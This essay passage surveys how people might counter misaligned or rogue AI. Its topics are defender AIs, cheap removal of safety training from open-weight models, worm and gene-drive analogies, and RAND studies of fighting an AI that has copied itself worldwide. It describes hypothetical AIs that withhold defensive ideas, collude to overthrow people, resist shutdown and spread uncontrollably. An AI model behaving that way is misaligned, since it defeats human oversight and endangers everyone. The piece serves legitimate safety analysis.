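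Kokotajlo thought that even a six-month lag behind a hostile superintelligence would probably be too long, and said he would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader. The companies might not stay that close, because making an AI trustworthy would delay them by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another commenter, found a six-month lag much less alarming. Building factories, robots and drones takes years, so an AI that relied on them could not turn a short lead into a quick victory.

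Much of this disagreement depends on how fast AI improves near the point where it overtakes people. A commenter on *The problem*, which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case, argued that three years of working with nearly human-level AIs would make it far more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. People could build and test several generations of defenders in that time, whereas if they had only three months they would have to use whatever they already had.

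Kokotajlo also questioned how much defenses can do alone. France might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker and still lose to a robot army that the same AI had built in the United States and China. He noted that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armor.

### Whether the defender would stay loyal

A second AI is no help if it has the same faults as the first. Suppose that a given way of training produces an AI with dangerous aims 20 percent of the time. If two AIs fail independently, the chance that both are dangerous is

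0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4 percent. If a shared mistake in the training method causes the failures, the chance could be as high as 20 percent, and the second AI would add nothing. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, suspected that even hundreds of competing companies would not provide much independence, since they would all use similar methods and data. In Kokotajlo's scenario, nobody has learned to make any AI loyal by the time it matters.

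Demski added that AIs would also be designing the defenses. If a particular filter or sensor would ruin a takeover plan, a hostile AI could avoid inventing it or produce a version that doesn't work. To check for this, Davidson suggested that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts included, the company could treat the omission as a warning sign and train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what such an omission meant, and thought a company that already trusted its AI would find an innocent explanation.

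Several hostile AIs might also join forces. Lukas Finnveden expected they would be able and motivated to overthrow people together and divide what they won. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with people and report the others, especially since people have courts and contracts to back up a promise. Finnveden agreed this could happen, but thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would make a good enough offer, even if doing so would save them.

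A narrow defender would avoid some of these problems. Nobody worries that Stockfish will change sides, because it can only play chess. Anthropic's classifier is similarly limited, which is a good reason to use such tools where they are strong enough. A machine able to defeat a superintelligence would be far more capable, and its builders would have to trust it with much more. Byrnes (2022) doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or more resilient societies would solve the problem of out-of-control AI. One of the few remaining options Byrnes considers is a friendly AI that fights the bad ones and does not let people correct it or switch it off, so its builders could not fix any mistake they had made in its aims.

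## What can a builder do once copies are out of its hands?

The friendly AI that Byrnes describes would not let its builders switch it off. Builders can also lose the ability to switch off a perfectly obedient system if other people have copies of it.

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can close an abuser's account, retrain the model overnight or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its two most advanced models in June 2026. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that companies that keep their weights private can also add classifiers to screen questions and answers.

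*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that people who download a model's weights run the model directly, so the developer cannot control what goes in or comes out. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the people the developer most wants to stop have the least reason to do so.

Publication also ends the builder's head start and its exclusive white-box access. The builder may still be the only one with the training data, but that doesn't let it stop a copy from running on someone else's computer.

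### Safeguards built into published weights

A developer can try to build protection into the weights before publishing them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. In 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, two safeguards meant to survive such training. Both push the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects toward random noise. TAR's designers tested it with 28 attacks and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of further training.

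Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the safeguard designers' own tests with small changes. For a safeguard called RepNoise, they shuffled the attacker's training examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the safeguard. Another safeguard, TAR, had the same problem. A safeguard that usually holds is little use once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can keep trying in private.

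*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The altered models scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully they answered harmful requests, and lost at most a tenth of their score on a test of general ability.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, since the model then has less to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them, they left out the 8 to 9 percent of documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. These models did much worse than the others on questions about such threats, but equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant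 scientific papers, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards.

The filtered models could still use a dangerous fact if someone showed it to them, such as through a search tool. Another safeguard prevented that, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who used both further training and search. The questions were only a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon, which takes much more than facts.

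Filtering raises an attacker's costs, but from a very low level. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and attacked it with 305 million. The developer therefore used

550 billion ÷ 305 million ≈ 1,800

times as much text as the attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this safeguard would now cost less than $100, provided that the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to train a model. They also tested filtering on specialized models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but it cost only about $80 to restore the largest model's performance.

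*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reported a stronger method, which suppresses a subject during the original training as well as filtering it out. In a test on a model of one billion weights, with medical knowledge as the harmless test subject, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied, a $100 attack would cost $2,000, which might deter a casual user but not a government or a criminal group.

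Slow relearning can also be a misleading measure of tamper resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rearranging the weights of an unfiltered model, without changing any of its answers, made it learn the dangerous material more slowly than a filtered model did. The resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore depend partly on how the weights are arranged, and not just on what was left out of the training data.

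All these costs fall on the first attacker only. Whoever succeeds can publish the altered model, and everyone else gets it for free.

### Why Robert Morris could not recall his worm

Open-weight models spread because people choose to download them, whereas a *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the earliest worms on November 2, 1988. Unlike the developers of language models, he had written his program by hand and knew what every line did.

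Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without being noticed, so he had it ask each computer whether it already had a copy. Administrators might have defended themselves by making their computers always answer yes. To get around that, Morris had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the copies would ask. A computer that received 70 requests would end up running about

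70 ÷ 7 = 10

extra copies, and many machines slowed to a halt. By the usual estimate the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

Once Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and keep it from returning. According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, the network was so clogged that the message did not get through until it was too late. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and published their own fixes within a couple of days.

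Morris had a countermeasure before anyone else did, but he couldn't deliver it because the worm had no channel for receiving his commands. Even an off switch does not necessarily give the builder an advantage. WannaCry had something close to one, and Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who had no part in the attack, triggered it by registering a web address that the program checked.

### Gene drives that halt or delete other gene drives

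People could clean up the Morris worm because every infected computer had an owner who could disconnect and repair it. A *gene drive*, a piece of DNA that an animal passes on to more than the usual half of its offspring, is harder to recall from wild insects because they have no owners. The common laboratory version produces Cas9, an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so a parent that inherited one copy passes it on to nearly all its young.

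In the ideal case, a parent passes on a chromosome without the drive only if neither of its own two carried it. If q is the share of chromosomes without the drive, and animals mate at random, the share in the next generation is q². Suppose that one chromosome in a thousand carries the drive at the start. After 12 generations, the share without it is

0.999^(2¹²) ≈ 0.017

so more than 98 percent have it. Mosquitoes can produce 12 generations in about a year. Real populations mix less freely, and some animals become resistant, but a small release could still change a whole species.

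The same technique can work against a drive. In 2015, researchers at Harvard used a second drive in yeast to overwrite the changes made by an earlier one. In 2020, Ethan Bier's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested two kinds of countermeasure in caged fruit flies. Both are short pieces of DNA that make no Cas9 of their own and use the target drive's Cas9 to spread. One kind disables the drive's Cas9 gene, which halts the drive but leaves it in place. The other cuts out the drive and takes its place on the chromosome. In some cages, the countermeasures spread through the whole population.

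A group at Imperial College London used a different method against a gene drive that can wipe out caged malaria mosquitoes by making females sterile. In 2021, it reported that a single release of males carrying a protein that blocks Cas9 had kept a caged population from collapsing.

All these tests took place in laboratories. In a 2017 mathematical study, Michael Vella and colleagues found that the outcome could depend heavily on how many animals people released and when. In some cases, the drive and the countermeasure both persisted, or rose and fell in cycles. Even a countermeasure that works leaves engineered DNA in the wild, and it can't bring back a population that has already died out. Stopping a drive that used a different cutting enzyme would also require a different countermeasure.

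Building a gene drive gives its makers only a small advantage in countering it. A countermeasure has to match the drive's DNA sequence, but anyone who catches an affected insect can read that sequence, much as British engineers learned how to counter German mines from a captured one. The makers' main advantage is that they can prepare before they release the drive. In 2014, Kenneth Oye, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues argued that nobody should release a drive until someone had tested a second drive that could reverse it. Esvelt has also proposed drives that lose one of their parts every few generations and eventually stop spreading without a countermeasure.

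### Why biologists expect defenses against mirror bacteria to fall short

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones throughout. Nobody has made one, and in a December 2024 article in Science, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to try. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project.

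The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away but might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules and rely on enzymes that would have trouble breaking down mirror proteins. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria in soil and water could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, and many predators could not digest them. Mirror bacteria might then spread with little to stop them.

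The ability to make mirror molecules would also provide some defenses. Chemists could produce mirror versions of existing antibiotics, and a few should work unchanged because they are identical to their mirror images. The group still expected defenses to fall short, because nobody can treat every forest, farm and wild animal the way doctors treat patients. Biologists could design a mirror bacterium that depended on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could later make a version without that dependence, just as people strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

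Some scientists think the warning goes too far. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to banning the transistor out of concern about cybercrime 30 years later. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in Nature in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is far beyond present science. Zhu worries that broad restrictions would hold back research on mirror molecules, which could be used as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 2024 group also wanted that research to continue, so much of the dispute is about which work to restrict.

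Biologists also disagree about whether a mirror bacterium could find enough to eat, since most sugars and proteins in nature have the wrong form for it. Ordinary bacteria can grow on some nutrients that have no mirror form, which suggests that a mirror bacterium could too, but conditions in soil or blood are much harsher than in a laboratory dish. Nobody can settle the question directly without making the organism. Unlike Britain, which had its radar-jamming foil ready before it had a defense against it, these biologists looked for a defense first and did not find one they trusted.

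### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread worldwide

An AI that copied itself onto computers around the world would spread as fast as the worm and be able to resist removal. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines what the United States could do if such an AI threatened humanity. The paper assumes that the AI can survive without human help. It considers three responses that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

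The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires on the ground. At full strength the field is about 50,000 volts per meter, so a one-centimeter wire would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of that, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

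Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

explosions, spaced out in time because the atmosphere has to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers could take this for the start of a war and fire back. The pulses might also wreck power grids that people need more than the AI does, especially if it has shielded machines or stored backups.

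Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but nobody has a single switch for it. Vermeer looked at three approaches:

- *Routing.* The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- *Names.* The system that turns website names into numerical addresses relies on 12 organizations, nine of them American. If all 12 stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. An AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on.
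- *Cables and exchanges.* Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchanges and about 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only keep the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove every copy, and they would have to organize that offline.

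Vermeer's remaining option is a specialized AI of one of two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Either would have to be good at breaking into computers, and the hunter/killer would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts. Vermeer doubts that people could give such an AI enough freedom to win and still control it. It might have a large advantage in computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal what it could. LeCun assumed that the two sides would have similar resources, so this contest would favor the specialized AI more than the one he described.

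Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and calls the specialized AI highly speculative, though more likely to work than the other options. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and measures that several countries had planned together. These could matter a great deal if people caught the AI before it spread.

These responses require nuclear weapons, authority over network companies or spare data centers, and hardly any of them depend on having built the AI. So once copies are widespread, governments and infrastructure owners have more power to stop the AI than its developer does.

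### What officials found missing in a crisis exercise

RAND also ran exercises simulating such a crisis, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Four groups played senior US national security officials in two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and had spread around the world.

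Before that second briefing, the players had trouble choosing a response because they didn't know who was attacking. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They could not easily do both, and waiting to find out would give the AI more time to spread.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second stage. They wanted ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, backups for essential services, communications the AI could not have compromised, and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also wanted to be able to analyze an AI model quickly, and noted that most of the people who could do so work for private companies. So even after losing control of the copies, the developer might still be able to help others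 understand what they were fighting.

The designers decided before play began that the AI would spread widely and refuse to communicate, so the players' pessimism is weak evidence of how likely that scenario is. The players' list of missing tools is more informative, because many of those tools would also help against a human attacker.

### Limits that people could set up beforehand

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues for building physical and institutional limits before any such crisis. Gruetzemacher was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper and starts from a similar worry. Stopping an AI's activity is only half the job, since hidden copies could start up again when people restore power and networks. If a cleanup removed 99.9 percent of 10,000 copies, ten would be left, and after ten doublings there would be

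10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240

which is more than before.

Gruetzemacher proposes limits that an opponent can't get around by being cleverer. Power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no computer can override. Robots could contain hardware that stops them unless they regularly receive fresh cryptographic permission from a system under human control. Such a robot would stop if nobody did anything, whereas Morris had to reach every copy of his worm to stop it. The method suits robots better than software, because an AI needs a factory to make robots without this hardware but can copy its weights to any computer powerful enough to run them.

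Some limits could work automatically, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Gruetzemacher thinks such circuit breakers would suit accidents in which many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. Against an AI that deliberately resists, Gruetzemacher recommends planned steps, from isolating one system to shutting down power and production across whole regions. The last steps could kill many people by interrupting food, water and medical care. Emergency food supplies and backup power would reduce that harm and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time.

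An online essay, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, gives another reason to work on this. If people could reliably stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, even one with published weights would no longer threaten humanity's survival, whoever was using it. Because this protection doesn't require control over copies, it is one of the few responses to open-weight models that don't depend on persuading developers not to publish.

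Gruetzemacher acknowledges large gaps in the plan. The plan doesn't explain how people would detect a rogue AI or confirm that they had found one, and the RAND players had found it hard to act without knowing that. A circuit breaker that cuts the connection whenever it fails would also make it easy for saboteurs to cause a blackout. Many of the limits would do little unless most countries adopted them, since an AI shut out of one country's power stations and factories could use another's.
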